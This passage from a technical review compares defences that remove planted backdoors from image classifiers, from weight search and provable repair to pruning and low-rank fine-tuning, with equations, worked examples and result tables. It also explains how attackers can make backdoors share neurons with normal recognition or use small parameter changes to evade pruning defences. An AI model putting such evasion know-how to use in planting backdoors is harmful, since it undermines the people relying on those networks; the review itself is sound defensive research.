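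The paper doesn't mention excluding images that really belong to the target class from the ASR, and it refers to adding the trigger to all test images. A tenth of the Fashion-MNIST images belong to each class, so if the target-class images were included, a repaired network that still recognised most of them would have an ASR of about 9%, far above the reported 0.07%. Either Sun and colleagues left these images out without mentioning it, or the repaired network almost never predicts the target class when the trigger is present, even when that is the right answer. The search would have encouraged the second outcome, because each triggered image of the target class that the network got wrong would have lowered the fitness. An attacker could then no longer use the trigger to make the network classify a shirt as a coat, but could use it to stop the network from recognising real coats. Recovered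 accuracy, measured over all classes, would show which explanation is right.

The choice of α mattered little for backdoors. Sun and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 0.9, and the loss of accuracy stayed below 1% on all three networks. The reduction in ASR was stable on traffic signs and digits, but shrank on fashion items as α grew. They offer no rule for choosing α in advance and leave the choice to the user. A defender who can only measure ASR with an inverted trigger would also have to use that measurement to choose α.

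### SHARPEN's optimiser

SHARPEN searches for a vector δ, which lists the changes to the selected weights. In convolutional layers it can narrow the selection further, to those weights in a filter whose product with the incoming activation is largest. It uses the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which samples candidates from a normal distribution and reshapes that distribution as it learns which candidates do well. The distribution is

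N(m, σ²·C),

where m is the centre, σ the overall step size and C a matrix that describes which weights tend to change together. The search begins at m = 0, meaning no change to the network. In each round, it draws a group of candidates, scores them, ranks them, and then moves m towards the best ones and adjusts σ and C to match. When the budget of evaluations runs out, it returns the best candidate from any round.

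CMA-ES differs from a particle swarm mainly in its use of the matrix C. Suppose that lowering one weight weakens the backdoor but harms ordinary recognition unless another weight rises by the same amount. In most successful candidates, the two weights will then have moved in opposite directions. CMA-ES records this pattern in C and draws more candidates like them, whereas a particle swarm keeps no such record and has to find the combination repeatedly. However, C has one entry for every pair of weights, which comes to 6.5 million entries for the 2,560 weights of five neurons in the digit classifier. This is why Sun and colleagues say in the SHARPEN paper that CMA-ES is feasible only after localisation has reduced the number of weights.

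The search minimises a sum of four parts:

D(δ) = w_pro·L_pro(δ)/L_pro(0) + w_acc·L_acc(δ) + w_act·L_act(δ)/L_act(0) + w_reg·‖δ‖².

L_pro measures the fault. In the backdoor experiments, it combines ASR and clean accuracy, with weights of 5 and 40 respectively. L_acc is the drop in clean accuracy compared with the unrepaired network, or zero if accuracy rises. L_act is the mean squared difference between the repaired network's activations on triggered images and the original network's activations on clean images. The last part is the sum of the squared changes, which discourages large edits. Dividing L_pro and L_act by their values before the repair puts them on comparable scales. The weights for the other three parts were w_acc = 20, w_act = 1 and w_reg = 0.001.

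These settings give accuracy far more weight than ASR, whereas CARE's α of 0.2 does the reverse. When Sun and colleagues varied one weight at a time, their default was always the best or nearly the best choice, but they tested this only on VGG13 with the BadNets attack.

CARE has no term like L_act. A search guided only by ASR and accuracy may leave neurons, such as h2 and h3 in the earlier example, still responding to the trigger. L_act penalises this response if the comparison includes the layer where it occurs. With a weight of 1, though, L_act influences the search much less than accuracy does.

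Computing L_act and the ASR requires triggered images. Sun and colleagues used real ones, taking 1,000 random samples from the test set for the repair and measuring ASR on the rest. This separates the repair and evaluation data more cleanly than the CARE experiments did, but a defender rarely has real triggered images. SHARPEN's localisation also uses a clean copy of the network from before the attack, so its results show what the search can do when the defender has nearly all the information that could help.

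### The 2026 retest on larger networks

The SHARPEN paper also contains the most demanding published test of CARE discussed here. Sun and colleagues planted BadNets, Blended and WaNet backdoors in three networks: VGG13 trained on CIFAR-10, ResNet18 trained on traffic signs, and VGG16 trained on ImageNet10, which has ten classes of larger photographs (224×224 pixels). They report relative changes, so CARE's cuts of 97.9% in ASR and 13.4% in accuracy on VGG13 with BadNets mean that ASR fell from 97.3% to about 2.0% and accuracy from 86.1% to about 74.5%. The table converts all the results for the two methods to absolute levels, with ASR before the slash and clean accuracy after it.

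| Network | Attack | Before repair | After CARE | After SHARPEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | BadNets | 97.3% / 86.1% | 2.0% / 74.5% | 0.9% / 85.6% |
| VGG13 | Blended | 98.8% / 86.2% | 1.8% / 81.5% | 1.9% / 85.5% |
| VGG13 | WaNet | 94.5% / 85.6% | 2.1% / 87.0% | 1.0% / 84.4% |
| ResNet18 | BadNets | 99.4% / 86.9% | 0% / 82.0% | 0.1% / 93.0% |
| ResNet18 | Blended | 99.9% / 86.1% | 16.8% / 81.0% | 0.0% / 86.5% |
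| ResNet18 | WaNet | 92.8% / 87.9% | 0% / 86.7% | 0.0% / 93.7% |
| VGG16 | BadNets | 94.6% / 90.7% | 94.6% / 88.2% | 0.2% / 80.4% |
| VGG16 | Blended | 99.8% / 88.2% | 98.1% / 86.7% | 13.0% / 85.9% |
| VGG16 | WaNet | 84.3% / 87.5% | 83.7% / 85.6% | 9.3% / 85.7% |

CARE did better on VGG13 and ResNet18 than the doubts about its 2022 results might have suggested. It cut ASR by at least 83% against three kinds of trigger, measured with the real trigger on held-out images. But accuracy fell by more than three points in four of the six cases. CARE's own check would have rejected those four repairs and prompted the user to choose a larger α.

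CARE barely reduced ASR on VGG16, despite more than nine hours of localisation and another hour and a half of search. The number of weights to search may be part of the problem. In a standard VGG16, the first dense layer has 4,096 neurons with 25,088 incoming weights each. If CARE selected a tenth of those neurons, its 20 particles would have had to find good values for about ten million weights. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025), a survey, lists the heavy computation its optimisation requires among CARE's limitations, along with the trade-off between repair and accuracy. The timings for the smaller networks are consistent with the first limitation, since the search took over 90% of the time, but on VGG16 localisation took 86% of it.

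SHARPEN nearly eliminated the backdoors in VGG13 and ResNet18, taking about half a minute for each repair. Repairing VGG16 took three minutes, and the results were more mixed. SHARPEN cut ASR by 99.8% for BadNets, but accuracy fell by 11.3%, from 90.7% to 80.4%. It preserved more accuracy against Blended and WaNet but cut ASR by only 87% and 89% respectively, and about one in eight images with the Blended overlay were still classified as the target class. In the same comparison, SAU, a specialised defence that retrains a network with adversarial examples, did better against WaNet on VGG16, cutting ASR by 96.3% and raising accuracy by 6.6%. It did much worse against Blended, where it cut ASR by only 34%.

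SHARPEN raised ResNet18's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.0% with BadNets and from 87.9% to 93.7% with WaNet. These gains are the paper's most surprising results, and they probably reflect a partial recovery of accuracy lost through the poisoning. In its tests of a different kind of attack, the paper includes a ResNet18 for traffic signs without a backdoor, which has an accuracy of 98.98%. The backdoored versions were eleven to thirteen points less accurate than that before repair, and the repair recovered about half of the difference with BadNets and WaNet but almost none of it with Blended. This explanation is an inference that Sun and colleagues do not make, and the networks may have differed in other respects.

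The inference fits SHARPEN's objective, which gives a large reward for clean accuracy. It also fits other results with BadNets. In the CARE experiments, a much smaller network for the same traffic signs had an accuracy of 96.57% with its backdoor, and in those of Wang and colleagues, the backdoor lowered a digit classifier's accuracy by only a third of a percentage point. An attacker who wants the backdoor to go unnoticed would also try to keep accuracy high. Repairing such a network could restore little accuracy and might well reduce it. The comparison also doesn't include ordinary retraining on the same clean images, so it can't show whether the gains required the search.

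The figures for the other methods may be unreliable, because two of them are impossible whether they are relative changes or percentage points. According to the table of results, the baseline INNER raises the accuracy of the ResNet18 with BadNets by 19.86%, which would bring it to 104%. Another baseline, AI-Lancet, reportedly raises the ASR of WaNet on the same architecture by 16.31%, which would bring it to 108%.

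### Sign reversal, freezing and probes

Repair doesn't always require a long search. AI-Lancet locates neurons by comparing the features behind faulty and normal behaviour, then reverses the signs of their values. If a neuron adds 3 to the target class's score when the trigger is present, it subtracts 3 after the reversal. This changes the score by twice as much as switching the neuron off would, and it also makes any useful contribution to ordinary images negative.

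The results in the SHARPEN comparison are consistent with this. On VGG13 with BadNets, AI-Lancet cut ASR by 100% and accuracy by 71.6%, so the network classified only about a quarter of ordinary images correctly. On VGG16 with BadNets, accuracy fell to about 15%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. With WaNet on VGG13, however, AI-Lancet cut ASR by 92.4% and accuracy rose slightly. The repair step took no measurable time, but localisation took close to an hour on each of the two smaller networks.

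According to Sun and colleagues, IDNN (2024) identifies critical neurons and freezes their outputs at fixed values. The weights stay the same, but a frozen neuron no longer passes on any information about the trigger or the rest of the image. CARE uses a similar intervention, do(x = β), for localisation, but IDNN keeps the value fixed permanently. The SHARPEN paper reports results for IDNN only on fairness tasks, not on backdoors.

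*Interpretability based Neural Network Repair* (2024) introduced INNER, which puts more effort into choosing neurons. A probe reads information out of a network's internal activations, and is usually a small classifier trained on them. INNER uses probes to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the unwanted behaviour, selects the faulty neurons from these estimates, and then optimises them. In the SHARPEN comparison, it reduced ASR by 75% to 85% on VGG16, where CARE had failed, and lost 4% to 6% of accuracy. The INNER paper also points out that overall accuracy can hide damage from a repair, which may leave some classes with much lower accuracy than others or make the network easier to fool with small changes to an image.

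### Repairs with a proof

None of these methods can guarantee its result. A search tests candidate weights on a sample of images, and the repaired classifier may behave differently on others. Provable repair instead solves a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which a solver either finds the best solution or proves that none exists.

Linear programs require the class scores to be linear in the unknown weights, and in a neural network they aren't. The common activation function ReLU passes on positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, so changing a weight can switch later neurons on or off. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced the method PRDNN, gets round this with a "decoupled" network that consists of two copies. One copy keeps its original weights and determines which neurons are on for a given image. The other computes the scores using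 that on-off pattern, and the repair changes the weights of one layer in this copy only. With the pattern fixed, each class score is a linear function of the changes Δ. The repair problem becomes

minimise ‖Δ‖ subject to s_c(x; Δ) ≥ s_j(x; Δ)

for every listed image x with correct class c and every other class j, where s is the score for a class. In practice, one also requires a small margin to avoid ties. The size ‖Δ‖ has to be one that a linear program can handle, such as the sum or the maximum of the absolute changes.

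The proof covers only the listed images. If a defender lists 50 triggered digits with their correct labels and the solver finds a solution, the repaired network will classify all 50 correctly. The proof does not extend to another digit with the same white square, or to any clean image not on the list. Minimising the size of the change makes harm to other images less likely, but this is a heuristic. The result is also no longer a standard network, since it needs both copies to run, which takes slightly more computation.

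A second version of PRDNN provides a proof that covers infinitely many inputs. The defender specifies a polytope, a region with flat sides such as all the blends between two images, and the correct behaviour inside it. If the network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, the region splits into pieces on which the network is linear. A linear function that satisfies a linear requirement at every corner of a piece satisfies it throughout the piece, so the method only needs to list the corners and enforce the requirement there. The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of dimensions.

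A backdoor is difficult to describe as such a region. For a 28×28 digit with a 4×4 white square, one could fix the 16 pixels of the square and let the other 768 vary freely. This region would contain every digit with the trigger, but also random noise. The digits would have different correct labels, so there is no single class to require for the whole region. Requiring only that the network not predict the target class would be wrong for images that belong to that class.

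APRNN, a later method, also uses linear programming and describes its regions by their corner points. Its results in the SHARPEN comparison show the limits of the guarantee. On VGG16 with BadNets, it reduced ASR by 88.2% with almost no loss of accuracy, but about 11% of the triggered test images were still classified as the target class. If the method fixed all the images it was given, as it is supposed to, these failures were all on images the guarantee did not cover. On ResNet18 with the Blended attack, it nearly eliminated the backdoor but lost 31.6% of accuracy, because the guarantee also doesn't cover clean images that the method wasn't given.

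*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method, ProRepair, is 5 to 2,000 times faster than earlier provable methods on listed inputs and generalises much better to others. It can also handle regions with 18 times as many dimensions. Its strongest result on regions was for safety properties, which specify the permitted outputs for a given range of inputs. ProRepair repaired all 36 violations, compared with 8 for the best earlier method. A safety property comes with its region already defined, but a defender facing a backdoor would first have to find a region that contains the attacker's images.

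## Switching neurons off

Pruning is simpler than searching for new weights because the new value is always zero. The defender only has to decide which neurons to switch off and when to stop. Pruning removes a neuron's function and cannot correct it, so it removes a backdoor with little loss of accuracy only if the neurons that carry the backdoor do little else. The defender also has to find those neurons without the trigger. The main pruning methods, published between 2018 and 2023, differ mostly in what they use instead of the trigger to find them.

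### Fine-Pruning: neurons idle on clean images

Gu and colleagues had found that a trigger activates neurons that stay inactive on ordinary images. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) inferred that a backdoor uses a network's spare capacity, and they based a repair on this idea. The defender runs clean images through the network and records each neuron's average activation. The defender then prunes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measures accuracy on clean images after each one. Pruning stops when accuracy has fallen by a preset amount. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer.

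Pruning goes through roughly three phases. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean images nor the trigger, so nothing changes. The next respond only to the trigger, so the attack success rate (ASR) drops while clean accuracy holds. After that, pruning removes neurons that the classifier needs for clean images.

Liu and colleagues stopped switching neurons off once accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. ASR fell from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, from 77% to 13% in a network that recognised spoken digits, and only from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector. The traffic-sign attack had no target class, so the 35% is the share of the detector's accuracy that the trigger still removed.

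The ASR dropped sharply only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, so this is not a small edit, even though it touches a single layer. A defender without the trigger also can't measure this drop. They can measure only clean accuracy, which doesn't show whether pruning has reached the backdoor yet.

Liu and colleagues then showed that an attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor share neurons with normal recognition. They therefore followed pruning with fine-tuning, a short period of retraining on clean images, and called the combination fine-pruning. In the best cases, it reduced ASR to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4%.

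### ANP: neurons that a small change can set off

A neuron that is idle on clean images may just be useless. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, instead looked for neurons that could do harm. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ lie between −ε and ε, and chose the values that most increased the loss on clean images. They tried this on three ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one clean and two with backdoors. For the same ε, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one and assigned most of the misclassified images to the target class, although none of the images contained a trigger.

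For example, suppose that on a clean image a neuron's weighted inputs add up to 2.0 and its bias is −2.1. The sum is −0.1, so with ReLU the neuron is inactive. With ε = 0.4, the perturbation can enlarge the weights by 40% and shrink the bias by 40%. The sum becomes 2.8 − 1.26 = 1.54, and the neuron is active without the trigger.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and solves

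min over m of [ α·L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α)·max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b) ].

Here L is the loss on the clean images, w and b are the network's weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by that neuron's factor. The term with α favors masks that keep the network accurate on clean images. The other term is the loss under the worst perturbation, so it favors masks that limit how much a perturbation can raise the loss. If the neuron in the example has a mask of 0.2, the same perturbation gives (0.2 + 0.4) × 2.0 − 1.26 = −0.06, and the neuron stays inactive.

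All masks start at 1. For each batch of images, ANP draws a random perturbation, moves it one step in the direction that raises the loss, and then moves the masks one step in the direction that lowers the whole objective. At the end, it sets masks below a threshold to 0 and the rest to 1. Pruned neurons lose their weights but keep their biases, which Wu and Wang found harms clean accuracy less than removing both. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel and would cancel the perturbation, so in these networks ANP perturbs and masks the rescaling factors instead.

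ANP needs few images because it has few numbers to set. Wu and Wang count 4,810 neurons in a ResNet18, compared with 11 million weights. They gave every method 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, and tested it against six attacks, including two clean-label ones. The table shows averages over the attacks, each run five times.

| Method | ASR left | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
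| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 12.4% | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 3.0% | 7.0 |
| Fine-Pruning | 21.3% | 2.0 |
| ANP | 1.2% | 1.5 |

The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 97.6% before the repair. ANP did best on both ASR and accuracy. Plain fine-tuning at the lower learning rate removed more of the backdoor than Fine-Pruning did, but it also reduced accuracy more.

### CLP: channels with outlying weights

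Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2022 together with trigger-activated change (TAC), needs no images at all. It scores a channel by an upper bound on how strongly its output can react to a change in its input, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. For a dense neuron h with weights w and the ReLU function, the bound follows from the neuron's formula:

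|h(a) − h(a′)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖a − a′‖,

where a and a′ are two sets of incoming activations and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If a comes from a triggered image and a′ from the same image without the trigger, the left-hand side is the size of the neuron's TAC. For a convolutional channel, CLP arranges the filter's weights as a matrix and takes its largest singular value, which is the most by which the matrix can stretch any input.

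Within each layer, CLP prunes channel k if its bound σ_k satisfies

σ_k > μ + u·s,

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the bounds in that layer and u is a setting. The assumption is that a faint trigger can have a large effect only by way of channels with unusually large bounds. But a large bound shows only that a channel could react strongly to something, which might be a feature of ordinary images.

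Suppose a layer has five channels with bounds of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 4.0. Their mean is 8.0/5 = 1.6. The squared deviations from the mean are 0.36, 0.25, 0.49, 0.36 and 5.76, which average 1.444, so the standard deviation is about 1.20.

| u | Threshold | Channel pruned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | the one with bound 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 3.40 | the one with bound 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.003 | none |
| 3 | 5.21 | none |

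The last channel is clearly an outlier, but CLP would not prune it at u = 3, the value that Iwahana and colleagues took from the original paper. Even a bound of 400 would not help, because the outlier also raises the standard deviation used to set the threshold. Among n values, none can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, so the limit is 2 for five channels. At u = 3, a layer needs at least eleven channels before CLP can prune any of them.

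Real layers are wider than that, but several backdoor channels can keep one another below the pruning threshold in the same way. If a few channels in a layer of 64 share one high bound and the rest share one low bound, CLP at u = 3 prunes the high ones only when there are six or fewer. With seven, each lies only 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, and CLP prunes none.

A lower u catches more backdoor channels but also more ordinary ones. If the bounds in a clean network followed a bell curve, about 0.1% of channels would exceed the threshold at u = 3 and about 7% at u = 1.5. For a ResNet18, which has 4,810 neurons, that would be about 6 channels at u = 3 and about 320 at u = 1.5.

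### RNP: unlearning, then recovering

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP; Li et al., 2023) goes back to using a small set of clean images. It first trains the network to increase its loss on these images until it no longer classifies them correctly. Because none of the images contains the trigger, this unlearning should harm ordinary recognition more than the backdoor. RNP then gives each channel a mask between 0 and 1 and adjusts only the masks to recover accuracy on the same images. Channels that serve the backdoor don't help recover accuracy, so their masks should end up low. RNP prunes the channels whose masks fall below a threshold.

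Like Fine-Pruning, RNP relies on the backdoor and ordinary recognition using different channels. RNP evaluates each channel by its contribution to correct answers, whereas Fine-Pruning uses how active the channel is.

### Reconstructing the trigger's effect

All four methods use a substitute for TAC, whereas Iwahana and colleagues estimate it as the smallest vector s that moves every clean image into a given class when added to the activations in the last hidden layer. The full problem has one condition for each pair of image and rival class, which makes 22,500 conditions for 2,500 images and ten classes. But if s moves the hardest image past a given rival class, it also moves all the others past it, so nine conditions are enough, one per rival class.

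Iwahana and colleagues decide whether the s of a class is unusually short by expressing its length as a number of standard deviations from the mean over all classes. On CIFAR-10, the target class lay 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the mean in six backdoored networks. The lowest class in a clean network lay 1.48 below, so a cut-off of 2 separates the backdoored networks from the clean one. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest class of a clean network lay 2.45 below, and the cut-off had to be 3.5. The limit of √(n − 1) applies here too. It is 3 for ten classes, so a cut-off of 3.5 could never flag anything on CIFAR-10. A defender with a new dataset would need some clean networks to set the cut-off.

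The entries of s also rank the neurons of the last hidden layer, since a large entry suggests a large TAC. Iwahana and colleagues found a high overlap between the highest-ranked neurons and those with the highest true TAC on all three of their datasets. Among the older methods, RNP did relatively well on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs but poorly on TinyImageNet.

Their main method does not prune these neurons, however. It fine-tunes the network on the loss

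ℓ(f(x), y) + β·ℓ(g(z + s), y),

where x is a clean image with label y, z its activations in the last hidden layer, g the final layer, and β a weight. The second term asks the network to give the correct class even after the simulated effect of the trigger. Any weight in the network may change, so what began as a way to locate neurons ends as a way to retrain.

### Retraining the whole network

Several other defences train the network without selecting particular neurons. NAD (neural attention distillation) fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images, then trains the original to respond to the same parts of each image as the copy does. I-BAU alternates between finding a single perturbation that makes the network misclassify many clean images and training the network to resist it. FT-SAM fine-tunes on clean images but calculates each step at nearby weights where the loss is higher, which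 favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. FST (feature shift tuning) pushes the final layer's weights away from their old values during fine-tuning, so the features feeding into that layer have to change too. SAU, which appeared in the SHARPEN comparison, creates adversarial images that fool both the backdoored network and the network being repaired, then trains the latter to classify them correctly.

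Iwahana and colleagues tested most of these methods against six attacks, including BadNets, Blended and WaNet. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, and each defender had a set of clean images 5% the size of the training set. The table gives ASR/clean accuracy, averaged over the attacks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Traffic signs, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.7% / 93.7% | 99.0% / 94.2% | 99.5% / 92.2% |
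| Fine-Pruning | 19.6% / 93.5% | 65.4% / 94.8% | 13.6% / 91.4% |
| ANP | 49.3% / 89.9% | 59.4% / 84.2% | 25.0% / 33.8% |
| CLP | 29.3% / 75.7% | 52.0% / 80.8% | 9.8% / 50.4% |
| RNP | 62.7% / 93.6% | 14.5% / 87.6% | 41.0% / 57.6% |
| FT-SAM | 2.0% / 92.9% | 34.1% / 94.6% | 6.5% / 90.3% |
| FST | 39.9% / 93.4% | 35.5% / 89.7% | 21.5% / 91.6% |
| SAU | 1.1% / 90.0% | 0.1% / 92.9% | 2.6% / 88.2% |
| TAC reconstruction | 2.4% / 92.2% | 2.4% / 93.9% | 1.7% / 89.4% |

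The older pruning methods did far worse than their early results suggested. In Wu and Wang's tests, ANP left an ASR of 1.2%. Here it left an average of 49.3% on the same dataset and architecture, even with five times as many clean images. ANP reduced ASR to less than 3% for BadNets, WaNet and an attack whose trigger varies from image to image, but left more than 90% for the other three attacks. One of those was Blended, at 91.1%, compared with the 0.5% that Wu and Wang had reported.

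The settings probably explain part of the gap. Iwahana and colleagues used one pruning threshold per dataset, and for ANP these ranged from 0.001 on TinyImageNet to 0.4 on traffic signs. RNP's result on CIFAR-10 also seems to come from pruning too few channels rather than the wrong ones. Its ranking agreed fairly well with the true TAC, but clean accuracy hardly moved and most of the backdoors survived.

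CLP failed in a different way against WaNet on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell to 10.2% and ASR rose to 100%, so the pruned network put nearly every image in the target class. CLP had apparently removed channels needed for ordinary recognition and kept the backdoor. On TinyImageNet, the same threshold of 3 worked much better against the backdoors, with an average ASR of 1.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 62.2% to 52.6%.

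TAC reconstruction was much more reliable than any of the pruning methods. The paper also claims that it outperforms existing defences, but the reported averages only partly support this. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, FT-SAM had a slightly lower ASR and slightly higher accuracy than TAC reconstruction. On traffic signs, SAU left less of the backdoor but lost about a point more accuracy. For ResNet50, the paper claims that its method beats all others on both measures, but FT-SAM, FST and Fine-Pruning all kept more clean accuracy.

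The authors also ran their rivals' methods themselves, mostly with public code, and researchers usually know best how to tune their own method. The setting matters too, since SAU was among the best methods here but did poorly against Blended in the SHARPEN comparison. TAC reconstruction assumes a single target class, and with clean images amounting to only 1% of the traffic-sign training data, it eliminated the backdoors but reduced clean accuracy from 94.2% to 70.2%.

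### A low-rank edit

There is a middle way between changing a few neurons and changing every weight. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, leave the original weights W of a layer frozen and add a correction,

W + ΔW, with ΔW = B·A (up to a constant factor),

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. The width r of B is the rank of the correction, and they use r = 8. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, W has 262,144 entries, while B and A together have only 8 × (512 + 512) = 8,192. This edit is small but not localised, since it can change all 512 neurons at once. What it restricts is the number of independent ways in which they can change.

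The method, LoRAcle, uses such corrections twice, first to find the target class. It trains a small correction towards each class in turn and measures the correction's size and its alignment with the existing weights. A backdoored network already has a shortcut to the target class, so the correction for that class should be small and well aligned. LoRAcle runs this test once with real clean images and once with images synthesised from the network. If both runs identify the same class, it repairs that class. Otherwise, it considers several.

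To repair a classifier, LoRAcle estimates a trigger as Neural Cleanse does, stamps it on clean images while keeping their true labels, and trains only the low-rank matrices B and A on these and on ordinary images. If the estimated trigger covers much of the picture, as it may when the real trigger is a warp, LoRAcle instead briefly fine-tunes the classifier on clean images. The estimate was compact enough for the low-rank edit in about 71% of cases.

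Arazzi and Nocera ran tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a traffic-sign dataset, using ResNet18, VGG19, DenseNet and a vision transformer. The attacks were BadNets, Blended and WaNet, at a poisoning rate of 20%. Every method again had access to clean images amounting to 5% of the training data.

| Method | Mean ASR left | Median ASR left | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 32.6% | 12.8% | 72.6% |
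| ANP | 32.2% | 9.3% | 76.9% |
| NAD | 12.7% | 9.8% | 64.5% |
| I-BAU | 8.3% | 5.6% | 54.6% |
| LoRAcle | 19.9% | 9.7% | 78.2% |

On these figures, pruning leaves about a third of the attack intact, NAD and I-BAU remove more but ruin the classifier, and LoRAcle offers the best compromise. ANP does about as well as LoRAcle in a typical case, though, with a slightly lower median ASR. Its mean ASR is higher because its failures are worse or more frequent. LoRAcle also fails badly at times, reducing ASR only from 98% to 92% against WaNet on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10.

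Arazzi and Nocera again ran these tests themselves, and the comparison is uneven. It covers only networks in which LoRAcle had identified the target class correctly, so LoRAcle's detection errors don't count against it. NAD and I-BAU were run only on ResNet18 and VGG19, so their averages cover a different set of networks. For LoRAcle, ANP and Fine-Pruning, Arazzi and Nocera kept the version of the network with the lowest ASR among those within five points of the original clean accuracy. This limits the loss of clean accuracy to five points, and the paper doesn't list NAD or I-BAU among the methods selected this way. Choosing by ASR also requires triggered images.

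The survey by Abad and colleagues partly supports the finding that NAD and I-BAU have poor accuracy. Both methods severely reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet, whatever the architecture. On CIFAR-100, however, NAD was one of the two best defences, with an ASR of around 25% and a clean accuracy between the mid-60s and mid-70s on convolutional networks. This support is not independent, because Arazzi and Nocera also co-wrote the survey.

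LoRAcle also depends on the backdoor being easy to find. On CIFAR-10, its candidates included the target class in 96% of networks at 20% poisoning but in only 42% at 1% poisoning. Its tests on networks without a backdoor are useful because a defender often won't know whether there is anything to repair. LoRAcle raised a false alarm on 12 of 48 clean networks, and the resulting repair lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on average. NAD and I-BAU lowered the accuracy of clean CIFAR-10 networks by 20 to 31 points on average.

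### What pruning costs, and what fine-tuning adds

The loss of clean accuracy from pruning depends heavily on the network. In tests by Iwahana and colleagues, ANP lowered accuracy by 4 points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, 10 on traffic signs, 25 on TinyImageNet and 58 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet50. CLP lowered it by 10 to 42 points in the same four settings. The 1.5-point loss that Wu and Wang reported for ANP therefore seems to reflect a favourable case or careful tuning. Fine-Pruning never lowered accuracy by more than 4 points, and raised it slightly on traffic signs. But Iwahana and colleagues pruned only 20% of the neurons when testing this method and then fine-tuned for 50 epochs, so the retraining may have restored accuracy lost to pruning.

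To separate the two steps, they also pruned the neurons that their reconstruction ranked highest, using the same pruning ratio as for Fine-Pruning. They then applied the same fine-tuning on clean images. The table shows averages over the six attacks, in the same format as before.

| Dataset (ResNet18) | Pruning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning | TAC reconstruction, without pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
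| CIFAR-10 | 46.0% / 90.7% | 47.9% / 93.5% | 2.4% / 92.2% |
| Traffic signs | 35.0% / 93.9% | 58.7% / 94.8% | 2.4% / 93.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 16.8% / 58.4% | 0.2% / 58.9% | 0.4% / 58.9% |

On all three datasets, fine-tuning recovered some clean accuracy, but its effect on the backdoor was unpredictable. On TinyImageNet, it accounted for most of the reduction in ASR in the cases where pruning had failed. For one attack, pruning left an ASR of 68.4%, and fine-tuning reduced it to 0.2%. On traffic signs, pruning had reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.3%, but fine-tuning brought it back to 98.8%. Fine-tuning probably reconnected parts of the backdoor that pruning had left in place, because the network could not have relearned it from clean images, which contain no trigger.

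Better localisation did not reliably lower the attack success rate (ASR) either. On CIFAR-10, Fine-Pruning's crude rule of removing idle neurons left an average ASR of 19.6% after fine-tuning, while removing the neurons with the highest reconstructed TAC left 47.9%. On TinyImageNet, removing idle neurons left 33.4% and removing the high-TAC neurons left 0.2%.

Fine-tuning removed the backdoors most consistently when its loss included a substitute for the trigger, such as the vector s in TAC reconstruction or the adversarial images in SAU. A loss computed only on clean images can be just as low with the backdoor in place as without it. If a defender prunes a model and then fine-tunes it on clean images alone, the ASR may rise again, so they should retest the model afterwards with the best available estimate of the trigger.

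## Backdoors that share neurons with normal recognition

Localised repair assumes that the backdoor sits in a few neurons that contribute little to recognising ordinary images. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) traces pruning defences to an early hypothesis that a backdoored network learns two distinct sets of features, so that each component belongs either to the main task or to the backdoor. This seems roughly right for many attacks. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 common attacks and found that they create prominent backdoor neurons, even when the trigger is invisible. It also found that backdoors planted with only small parameter changes can resist defences that look for unusual neurons.

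Ordinary training doesn't force a network to use separate neurons for the backdoor and for normal recognition. If a neuron already raises the target class's score, making it respond to the trigger as well lowers the loss just as effectively as using an idle neuron.

### One neuron with two functions

Suppose the target class is the digit 4, and a neuron that responds to part of the shape of a 4 adds 2 points to the score for 4 on clean images of 4s. After poisoning, the trigger activates the same neuron more strongly, so it adds 3 points to the score for 4 on triggered images of other digits. The table shows what happens to a triggered 7 and a clean 4 when a defender weakens the neuron.

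| Neuron's output | Triggered 7: score for 4 / for 7 | Clean 4: score for 4 / for 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 / 6 (wrong) | 6 / 5 (right) |
| Halved | 6.5 / 6 (wrong) | 5 / 5 (tie) |
| Switched off | 5 / 6 (right) | 4 / 5 (wrong) |

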